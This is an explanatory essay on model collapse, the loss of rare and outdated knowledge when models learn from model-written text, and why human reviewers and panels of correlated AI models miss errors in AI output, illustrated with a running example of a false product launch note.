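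Even if each version reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, a rare case can disappear by chance. A case with frequency $\pi$ is missing from a sample of $n$ texts with probability $(1-\pi)^n$, so the chance that the large-file problem is missing from the first 1,000 texts the model writes is $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$. A problem behind one question in 20 is practically certain to appear. If the large-file problem is missing, the next version has no examples of it to learn from, and neither do later versions. If it does appear, there is a similar risk of losing it the next quarter. After four quarters, the chance that it has disappeared permanently is about 69%.

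Much of the debate about model collapse, the degradation of models trained on model-generated data, starts from a *Nature* paper by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In what they call early collapse, a model loses rare cases. In late collapse, its output varies much less and bears little resemblance to the original data. They consider sampling the main cause, because a finite sample can miss rare cases. Collapse can also be partly due to a model being too simple to represent the data, or learning it imperfectly during training.

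Researchers fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations of the passages, and trained the next generation on those continuations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The first model's perplexity on real text was 34 (lower is better), and later generations were 20 to 28 points worse.

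In a second version of the experiment, the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation and found only minor degradation. This version also used ten passes through the data instead of five, which may account for some of the difference, but the result suggested early on that collapse depends on whether some of the original data is kept.

### Whether keeping the original data prevents collapse

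For *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so even the original data was synthetic. The error on unseen stories kept rising when the stories each generation of models wrote replaced the previous set, but it stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain this, because the error also rose, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old stories with ever larger sets of new ones.

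They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after $n$ generations the error is $n$ times that of the first. With accumulation, generation $i$ adds error proportional to $1/i^2$, and the total never exceeds $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$ times the first generation's error.

Rare details can disappear even when the average error stays within a limit. In the same study, image models trained on photographs of faces slowly got worse even when the researchers kept all the data, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and Dey) also found slow degradation when data accumulated but each generation trained on a fixed-size subset.

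Part of the dispute is about how to define model collapse. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, so they read the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents it.

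Schaeffer and colleagues also criticize experiments in which each generation's data replaces everything before it, because older data remains available after a model is trained. They don't expect the largest models to decline catastrophically, but they do expect some rare data to disappear. They consider it unclear how much will be lost and how quickly. This milder kind of collapse matters most for error correction, because a support model's average score can stay high even after it has lost information about the large-file problem.

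By 2026, both sides accept that a model line trained only on its own output gets worse and that outside information can stop the decline, but they still disagree about how serious the problem is in practice. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues trained existing models further over several rounds. Accuracy fell consistently when the synthetic share was high, and selecting better synthetic text only partly helped. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves, for a simple statistical model, that a steady share of real data works better than a shrinking share with the same total. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

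Other results show that synthetic text isn't harmful in itself. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models that were trained entirely on synthetic text and performed competitively with models of similar size. Most of this text came from passages in 58,698 Wikipedia articles, so it had a source outside the model. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). They found no degradation from rephrased web pages, but signs of collapse with textbooks that a model had written from outlines. Both studies cover a single round of training, so they can't rule out losses over many rounds.

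### Copies that lose facts and copies that go out of date

Most of this research assumes that the truth stays the same while models copy it. But an organization's facts change, so even a perfect copy can become wrong. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) separates errors in copying from changes in the facts, using ideas from research on how human cultures keep or lose skills.

Lossy copying leaves out facts that are still true, as when the support model stops mentioning that large files fail. A stale answer was copied correctly but is now out of date, as when a model still gives port 8000 after the service has moved to 8080.

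Let $q_t$ be the share of facts that generation $t$ of a model has right. Le's formula for the next generation is

$$q_{t+1} = \phi + (1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)\,q_t.$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of facts supplied by fresh knowledge, which is newly obtained from the world rather than copied from existing records or models. Copying fidelity, $\sigma$, is the probability that a fact survives copying, and $u$ is the probability that it changes between generations. The next generation has a fact right if fresh knowledge supplies it. Otherwise, the previous generation must have had it right, copying must have preserved it, and it must still be true.

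The share eventually settles where $q_{t+1} = q_t$, which gives

$$q^* = \frac{\phi}{1-(1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)}.$$

Suppose copying preserves 95% of facts ($\sigma = 0.95$) and 5% of facts change between generations ($u = 0.05$). Together with Le's companion formula for outdated facts, these values give the following long-run shares, rounded to whole percentages.

| Share supplied by fresh knowledge (φ) | Right (%) | Outdated (%) | Missing (%) |
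|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 81 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 53 | 16 | 31 |
| 0.02 | 17 | 12 | 71 |

The decline takes time. With $\phi = 0.02$, a model line that starts with every fact right still has about 62% right after five generations, although that share eventually approaches 17%.

Lossy copying and staleness can also produce the same accuracy. With $\phi = 0.10$, 69% of facts are right whether copying loses 5% of facts in an unchanging world or copying is perfect and 5% of facts change. The other 31% are missing in the first case and outdated in the second. Outdated answers are harder to notice, because each was once correct and old documents may still support it.

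### Tests on two books and 2,000 invented people

Le tested lossy copying on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*, using simple models that choose each word mainly based on the two before it. Each generation learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks, some fresh from the book and the rest written by the previous generation. Le counted how many rare words, meaning those outside the book's 1,000 most common, remained in the training text relative to the starting text. The table shows this rare-word coverage for Darwin's book, and the results for *Moby-Dick* were similar.

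| Training text | Coverage from the fresh part alone | Coverage after 12 generations |
|---|---|---|
| No fresh text | none | 0.20 |
| 10% fresh | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 30% fresh | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 50% fresh | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| All earlier text kept | not applicable | 1.00 |

Fresh text made up a tenth of the total but supplied 15% of the rare words, and copying preserved enough of the others to keep coverage at 49%. The share of fresh text is therefore not the same as $\phi$. A simulation that only drew words at random according to their frequency predicted the final coverage to within 0.01, so the loss in these models came almost entirely from sampling.

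Keeping all earlier text guarantees a perfect score, because the original words never leave the collection. Even so, the model's perplexity on real text from Darwin's book ended at 1.3 times its starting value, about the same as with 50% fresh text. Keeping the originals doesn't stop synthetic text from becoming a growing share of the training text.

To study staleness, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and fine-tuned OPT-125m on sentences about where they lived. Between generations, each person moved with a set probability. Fresh sentences gave the person's current city, while the previous model wrote the synthetic ones. Le restarted some model lines from the original OPT-125m every generation and kept training the latest version in others.

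With 30% fresh text and nobody moving, the lines that restarted got 19% of the cities right and those that continued got 65%. When 40% of people moved between generations, the restarted lines got 12% right and gave outdated cities in 8% of all answers, while the continued lines got 28% right and gave outdated cities in 21%. A company that keeps training its latest model may therefore get both more right answers and more outdated ones than if it restarted.

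The formula, fitted only to the lines where nobody moved, predicted accuracy in the changing world to within about 0.02 on average for people mentioned less often. It failed for those mentioned most often and fitted the lines with continued training poorly. All the models were small, and each invented person had only one fact to learn. The formula is more useful for understanding what fresh knowledge does than for forecasting how much a particular company's model will forget.

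### Filters that keep the most plausible text

Companies usually filter model-written text before training on it, often by keeping the text that another model rates most probable. Le found that this can make the loss of rare knowledge much worse. After OPT-125m had learned from its own Wikipedia-style text for ten generations, rare-word coverage was 0.05 when each generation kept the half of the output that the model rated most probable, compared with 0.57 when it kept a random half.

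Rare facts tend to look improbable, so a filter for plausible text may remove them along with mistakes. For example, a sentence about an importer that fails only on very large files resembles little else in the support archive. When Le instead used a filter that favored rare words in the Darwin experiment, coverage rose from 0.20 to 0.56, but the model got worse at predicting real text because the filter also kept the errors around those words.

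The theoretical paper *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* argues that a model can avoid collapse by filtering its output according to its own confidence. The two results may be compatible if a model is sometimes more confident when it is correct, as it might be for arithmetic. A model has less reason to be confident about a rare but true fact.

Le argues that a filter's effectiveness depends on where it gets its information. Unlike a filter based on resemblance, one that checks a claim against a test result can keep an unusual truth and reject a plausible mistake. Le didn't test such a filter and relies on other researchers' work for the claim.

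### Rogers' paradox

All of these remedies depend on somebody continuing to find things out. In 1988, Alan Rogers modeled a population in which people either find out for themselves what works, which takes effort, or copy somebody else without that effort. Copying benefits people while it is rare, because the person they copy has probably found out recently. As it spreads, people increasingly copy other copiers, whose knowledge may be out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than people who find out for themselves. By then, the average person is no better off than if nobody had copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

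Le applies this to people who can ask an AI model and whose later writing trains the next version. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, finding it themselves subtracts $c$, and asking subtracts nothing. Someone who finds the answer themselves gains $1-c$, and someone who asks gains the model's accuracy, $a$, on average. People switch to whichever option gains them more until $a = 1-c$. If $c$ is 0.3, the model settles at 70% accuracy. If copying is perfect, 5% of facts change between versions, and the model adds no text of its own to the training data, only about 12% of people need to keep finding answers themselves to maintain that accuracy. A better model doesn't raise this long-run accuracy, because people respond by relying on it more.

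The strict paradox depends on everyone facing the same cost. When Le let the cost vary between 0 and 0.6, the average payoff was 0.84 with the model and 0.70 without it, and people with the highest costs gained most. The average payoff was higher still, at 0.93, when people who asked could check the answer at a cost of 0.05 and found out for themselves when it was wrong. None of this has been tested on real users.

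*When does selection favor learning from the old?*, which adds age groups to Rogers' model, cites a more general result that culture benefits a population only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. An assistant helps individual learning in this way when it takes someone to the importer's decision note. A separate model by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, discussed later, covers the incentive to gather knowledge.

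### Companies that train models and companies that rewrite pages

The experiments apply most directly to organizations that repeatedly fine-tune models on their own documents, including some that earlier models wrote. A company that only searches its documents with a vendor's model doesn't have this training loop.

Medical records offer a nearly direct example of models learning from model-written text. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 216,307 radiology reports, then trained each new generation only on the previous one's reports. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample they checked. In their wider tests, the rate at which models gave reassuring reports despite life-threatening disease tripled to 40%.

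Ordinary measures could miss the decline. On a separate set of clinical notes, the models became more confident about their own text while their perplexity on real notes rose from 17 to 787. On eye-clinic notes, vocabulary more than tripled, which looked like an improvement, but many of the new words were irrelevant. The experiment was a worst case, because no real notes entered the training data after the first generation. Mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved more variety, but generating more synthetic data didn't help.

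A model's factual accuracy can also decline before its style does. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, repeatedly retrained a small Google model and found a stage in which it still followed the required answer format but got more answers wrong. A company that judges its support model by whether the answers look right would be late to notice such errors.

Starting each round from a pretrained model gives limited protection. In Le's Wikipedia experiment, OPT-125m kept 59% of the rare words without any fresh text, compared with the 33% expected from random sampling, probably because it had already learned many of them in its original training. That would not protect knowledge such as the importer's large-file problem, which was not in any outside model's original training.

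Model collapse is only an analogy for a team that rewrites a wiki without training a model, but part of it holds. Once a condition is missing from every page the assistant reads, further rewriting can't restore it, and someone has to recover it from a source record or by direct observation. In Le's terms, $\phi$ would be the share of claims the team renews this way each round, and $\sigma$ would be the share of the remaining claims that survives rewriting.

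Training and rewriting lose details in different ways, however. Training favors what appears often, so a fact mentioned once may leave almost no trace. An assistant rewriting a page can read every sentence on it, including a condition that appears only once, and an instruction to preserve conditions may help. Le's word-frequency predictions therefore don't show how much a wiki will lose. A wiki is also easier to repair than a trained model, because an editor can restore a single missing sentence.

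The essay *When AI summaries become your sources* suggests checking for lost detail by asking whether a page could describe any company in the industry. This could reveal a page that has become generic, but it would miss the importer's false launch note because the note is specific.

Keeping all the old text is also a less complete remedy for a wiki than it looks in the experiments. Le tested it only on books, whose contents don't change. A company's full archive preserves the importer's decision note, but also outdated facts such as port 8000.

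## Why people reviewing AI output miss its errors

Even if the archive still holds the importer's decision note, somebody has to open it, compare it with the launch note, recognize that the customer approval is missing, and object before the launch goes ahead. Reviewers fail at these steps for different reasons, so fixing one problem may not help much with the others. For example, a link to the decision note doesn't give anyone time to read it.

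### Opening the source

The best figures on how often people open sources come from web search. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used March 2025 browsing data from 900 US adults. Pew reran their 68,879 different Google searches in April, and 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary. On pages with a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1%.

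This wasn't an experiment, and searches with a summary differed from those without one. Google produced a summary for 53% of searches of ten or more words but only 8% of one- or two-word searches. People who type a full question may want one short fact and leave once they have it. The summaries could also have changed between March and April. So the drop from 15% to 8% can't all be attributed to AI. The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, but many of the searches were probably too trivial to be worth checking.

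Suppose readers of the importer's FAQ follow its link to the launch note at the same 1% rate. If 50 people read the FAQ, the chance that at least one opens the launch note is $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$. Anyone who does will find the same false approval there, and will still have to go through the summary to reach the decision note.

Employees have more reason to check AI output than someone searching at home, but data on how often they do is scarce. Individual cases show that whole organizations can fail to check. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) cites a study of two US police departments that routinely used an AI system to analyze audio from officers' body cameras without assessing its accuracy. In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that cited academic works that don't exist. Anyone who tried to open those sources would have found this out.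 Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the false citations after publication, partly because the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of.

### Looking for rare errors

Reviewers who do open the source may still miss an error because they rarely encounter one. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

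Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, helps explain why reviewers miss errors. Suppose each claim in a summary gives the reviewer some level of suspicion, $s$, and the reviewer flags the claim if $s$ exceeds a threshold. For correct claims, $s$ follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For wrong claims, the distribution has the same shape but a higher average, $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"). $d'$ is called sensitivity because the higher it is, the better the reviewer can tell wrong claims from correct ones.

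If a missed error and a false alarm are equally costly, the reviewer should flag a claim when it is more likely to be wrong than right. A suspicion level of $s$ is $e^{d's - d'^2/2}$ times as likely to come from a wrong claim as from a correct one. If a share $p$ of all claims is wrong, correct claims outnumber wrong ones by $(1-p)/p$ to 1, so the first number has to exceed the second. Solving for $s$ gives the best threshold:

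$$s^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

When half the claims are wrong, the logarithm is zero and the threshold is 1, so a reviewer with $d' = 2$ catches 84% of the errors. When only 2% are wrong, the threshold rises to about 2.95, which is above the average suspicion a wrong claim causes, so the same reviewer catches only 17%.

The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases and is right to raise the threshold, given how much each kind of mistake is assumed to matter. With 1,000 claims and a 2% error rate, a reviewer who kept the threshold at 1 would flag about 155 correct claims to catch 17 of the 20 errors.

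The result depends heavily on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. If it is 49 times as bad, the best threshold at a 2% error rate goes back down to 1, and the reviewer should again catch 84%. Telling customers they can have an unapproved importer may well be that harmful to the company. But the reviewer deals with the delay and embarrassment of a false alarm, and may never hear about the missed errors.

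A better AI system can therefore lower the share of errors that the reviewer catches while still improving the records. Under the equal-cost assumption, the reviewer misses about 80 of the 500 errors in every 1,000 claims when half the claims are wrong, and about 17 of the 20 when 2% are.

The 17% figure illustrates the mechanism and isn't a forecast. Wolfe's volunteers found 93% of targets when half the images contained one. From that rate, the same formula predicts that they would find about 47% at 1% prevalence, but they found 70%. There is also some dispute about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggested that people had often seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Wolfe's group later found that allowing corrections didn't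 remove the effect in a harder search of simulated luggage.

The effect also occurs among experts at work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the 100 cases as a single set, they missed 12% of the cancers. An organization can plant errors in AI output in the same way to measure how many its reviewers miss.

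All these studies used images. The size of the effect is less certain for AI-written text, because a reviewer can check a summary one claim at a time, which is harder to do with a mammogram.

Another reason people look less carefully is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. The gauges were equivalent to a source record, since the students could see them throughout and knew they were always accurate. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed was wrong, they followed it about 65% of the time.

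### When the summary changes what a witness remembers

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) found in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* that reading a wrong summary can distort what people recall about something they saw themselves. An engineer who attended the importer meeting may therefore still need the decision note to check the summary, because a wrong summary could change their memory of the meeting.

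Researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarize two 25-second animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian, five times per clip. The clips differed mainly in whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 19 of the 20 summaries omitted the collision, and that the average summary left out 51.6% of the central details.

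Two short clips and one prompt are too small a sample to estimate a general error rate. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) used more varied material, and its results were better but still poor. Of its AI summaries of 120 clips, 64.2% included every legally relevant event and 55% had no factual errors.

In the memory experiment, 331 US adults watched one of the crash clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the original video. In half the conditions, the researchers had edited the summary to name the wrong sign. Among the 328 people in the main analysis, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so the misleading summary must have drawn some people toward the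 wrong answer. They still remembered the video in general, since 96.6% recalled that the crash happened in daytime.

Knowing that AI had written the text didn't help. The researchers told some participants that an AI system had written it and others that a professional transcriber had. Among people who read the misleading version, 46.3% chose the right sign when they thought AI had written it and 43.4% when they thought a person had, according to *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Khusainov, 2026), a Russian report on the study. *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) also reports that people's trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference.

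Sim and colleagues found that the models' most common error was omission, but their memory experiment replaced one detail with another. They didn't test whether a summary that leaves out the collision makes viewers forget it, and their result covers only one planted error about one detail.

It is also unclear whether the summary changed anyone's memory. In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that in experiments of this kind, people who never noticed the original detail may adopt the later one. Since the wrong sign was one of the two answer choices, the new experiment can't rule this out. The distinction matters less for error correction than for psychology, because in both cases a person who was there will accept the wrong account.

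Other experiments have had mixed results. A 2025 MIT Media Lab study divided 180 people among five conditions. According to Hedrih (2026), *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, people formed more false memories when a chatbot inserted false details into a conversation, but a misleading summary alone didn't produce a statistically significant increase. With about 36 people per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

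Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested some remedies in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report on it. Errors in the report impaired people's memory of the incident, but much less if they actively monitored the report for errors or watched the footage. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the researchers call the protection "partial". The result still suggests that careful checking and access to the source both help somewhat. The engineer would be better off rereading the decision note, or at least writing down what they remember, before opening the summary.

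### Whether reviewers keep the skill to recognize errors

Reviewers who weren't present have to rely on their knowledge of the subject. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was correct, radiologists at every experience level got about 80% of the cases right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 20% right, and even very experienced ones got only 46%.

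If people need expertise to recognize AI errors, it matters whether they keep that expertise while using AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined this in a 2025 study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. After four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, their doctors used it on some days and worked without it on others.

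The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

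The doctors may have come to depend on the highlighting and searched less carefully when it was missing. This would support Gerlach and Lange's theory that expertise fades when people rely on predictions. But the study was observational, so other changes could explain the result. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI system arrived, and tired doctors may find fewer growths. The two periods also involved different patients, and nobody knows how many adenomas they had.

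Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the AI-assisted examinations, which is also below the original 28.4%. AI assistance has generally raised detection in randomized trials, so something besides lost skill may have lowered the rates in the second period. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then tested everyone without it would show more clearly whether using AI erodes skill. It could also test whether doctors can still spot the AI's mistakes, which the Polish study didn't measure.

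### Objecting

A reviewer who suspects an error must still be willing to contradict the AI system, or the colleague who passed on its output. In Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, radiologists did this routinely in one of three departments at a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months, the researchers studied 40 radiologists and observed more than 1,000 diagnoses. In each department, radiologists formed an opinion before looking at the AI result. Their opinion differed from the result in most cases, and none of the AI tools gave reasons.

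The chest radiologists, who were looking for small lumps that might be lung cancer, investigated these disagreements. They zoomed in on the area the tool had marked, changed the contrast, scrolled through neighboring layers of the scan and compared it with older scans. When the tool marked three spots that one doctor hadn't flagged, he examined each one, accepted two and rejected the third. Lebovitz and colleagues call such methods "AI interrogation practices".

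In the breast and pediatric radiology departments, radiologists either regularly ignored the AI or accepted its output without much reflection. The breast radiologists saw over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. They usually glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them, and one said that evaluating the results wasn't worth her time. The pediatric radiologists used their tool to estimate the maturity of children's bones from a hand X-ray. Its results often puzzled them, and they couldn't work out which bones it had considered.

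The tool led doctors in the chest department to change some of their judgments and feel more certain about the final ones, but they could have become more certain without becoming more accurate. For breast cancer, the researchers note that nobody could tell whether ignoring the AI had helped or harmed patients without following their health over time.

The evidence doctors could examine may explain part of the difference between departments. A chest scan has many layers that a doctor can view from different angles, while the bone tool's users had one flat X-ray and a textbook of standard images. The chest radiologists also believed that the tool sometimes found things they had missed, which made the extra work seem worthwhile. An employee who reads an AI summary of a meeting usually has a harder task than any of these doctors. They haven't formed their own opinion first, so no disagreement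 alerts them to a possible error, and they may have only the summary to examine.

Confidence in one's own judgment probably matters too. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident that the AI could do the task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident that they could do it themselves reported more. Time also mattered. One person in sales with a daily quota said there was little room to think about the AI's output.

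These are correlations between people's own reports, and people may have good reason to think less about tasks the AI does well. The survey also asked about effort, so it doesn't show how many errors people found. But the findings fit the idea that the people most likely to challenge an AI answer are those who could have produced one themselves.

### Why distrust doesn't locate errors

404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* reports that about half of the people who received "workslop" in the BetterUp and Stanford survey came to see the colleagues who sent it as less creative, capable and reliable. Only about a third said they had told teammates or managers about such work, so many people noticed a problem and didn't report it.

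A worker who trusts a colleague less still doesn't know which sentence in that colleague's report is false. In signal detection terms, distrust lowers the threshold for flagging a claim but doesn't change sensitivity ($d'$). To catch more errors without many more false alarms, the reviewer needs higher sensitivity, which could come from comparing each claim with its source. The table gives the expected results for three reviewers who each read 1,000 claims, of which 20 are wrong. The sensitivity of 4 for the reviewer with the source is an illustrative assumption.

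| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct claims flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviewer ($d' = 2$, threshold 2.95) | 3 | 2 |
| Distrustful reviewer ($d' = 2$, threshold 1) | 17 | 155 |
| Reviewer who compares claims with sources ($d' = 4$, threshold 2.97) | 17 | 1 |

The distrustful reviewer catches many more errors than the ordinary one. This helps if someone then checks all 172 flagged claims against the sources, because it narrows the search. But 155 of those claims are true and only 17 are false, and a team that keeps finding nothing wrong will probably stop investigating. If the team instead discards every flagged claim, it loses the 155 true ones.

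Distrust may lower the threshold less than people think. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants who could use both AI summaries and user reviews generally said they were skeptical of the summaries and ranked them below the reviews. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way, and they often swayed people who had marked them as unhelpful. Someone on the importer team could sincerely say they never trust AI summaries and still plan the launch around one.

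## How a shared AI source reduces independent knowledge

Colleagues can also catch an error without opening the source, by comparing what they learned separately. Suppose the sales manager reads in the assistant's answer that customers can have the new importer, but the tester remembers from the meeting that nobody approved customer rollout. When they talk, they discover that at least one of them is wrong and have a reason to look up the decision note. If the tester had skipped the meeting and asked the assistant too, they would have agreed and had no reason to check the note.

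The value of a second opinion depends on how often two people make the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the arithmetic for two AI models that check the same claims, which also applies to people. Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same false claim only 0.5% of the time, and disagreement exposes nine in ten of the better checker's mistakes. But if the weaker checker repeats every mistake the better one makes, both accept the same 5% of false claims, and disagreement exposes none of the better checker's mistakes.

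Most pairs fall somewhere between. With error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the errors, both checkers accept the same false claim at the rate

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In this example, a correlation of 0.3 raises the rate at which both checkers are wrong from 0.5% to about 2.5%, so disagreement exposes only half of the better checker's mistakes. Mistakes that people or systems make together are *correlated errors*, and they make agreement weak evidence of truth. Two employees who repeat the same answer from the same assistant are an extreme case.

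### How often different models make the same mistakes

A company that consults several models may not get independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those built by different companies.

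Random guessing is a low standard, because some wrong answers tempt everybody. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, therefore included a human comparison. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

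independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2, and adding any number of similar models could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of such cases.

Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three datasets, about twice as many as the models. This comparison probably favors people, because whatever answer most of the human annotators chose counted as correct, even if it was wrong.

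Stronger models also fail on the same problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, and shared training isn't the only possible cause. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) points out that question wording or mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern.

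Choosing models from different families seems to help little. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgments, that rate rose slightly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success by measuring how differently 38 models constructed their responses, regardless of brand. When groups of five models were chosen for these differences, their majority votes were wrong about 10% less often than those of equally capable groups.

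Taking a vote among models can also discard useful disagreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Checking the source when a single model dissents may be better than outvoting it.

All these tests covered things the models could have learned in training or worked out. The importer decision is different, because every model has to look it up. If five models search the same index and find the launch note, they will all give the same wrong answer, even if their training was very different.

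### When AI-written papers outvote the evidence

The same problem can affect a summary of many documents. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models a large collection of papers on a yes-or-no question. Some authors work carefully and independently, and each of their papers is right with probability $q$. The other papers adopt one AI system's answer, so they are either all right or all wrong. A summary then reports the majority answer.

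Suppose there are 1,000 papers, careful papers are right 80% of the time, and the AI system is wrong on this question.

| AI-written papers | Careful papers with the right answer | All papers with the wrong answer | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | Right |
| 300 | 560 | 440 | Right |
| 400 | 480 | 520 | Wrong |

If $s$ is the share of AI-written papers, the summary is right as long as $q(1-s)$ exceeds one half. The threshold is therefore

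$$\bar{s} = 1 - \frac{1}{2q},$$

which is 37.5% when $q = 0.8$. Above that share, the summary repeats the AI system's answer, whatever it is.

This can make the summary worse even if the AI-written papers are individually better. Suppose the AI system is right on 90% of questions and a careful author on 80%. In a large literature below the threshold, the summary is almost always right, because the careful authors' mistakes are scattered and the majority is still right. Above the threshold, the summary is wrong on the 10% of questions the AI system gets wrong, and so is everyone who reads it.

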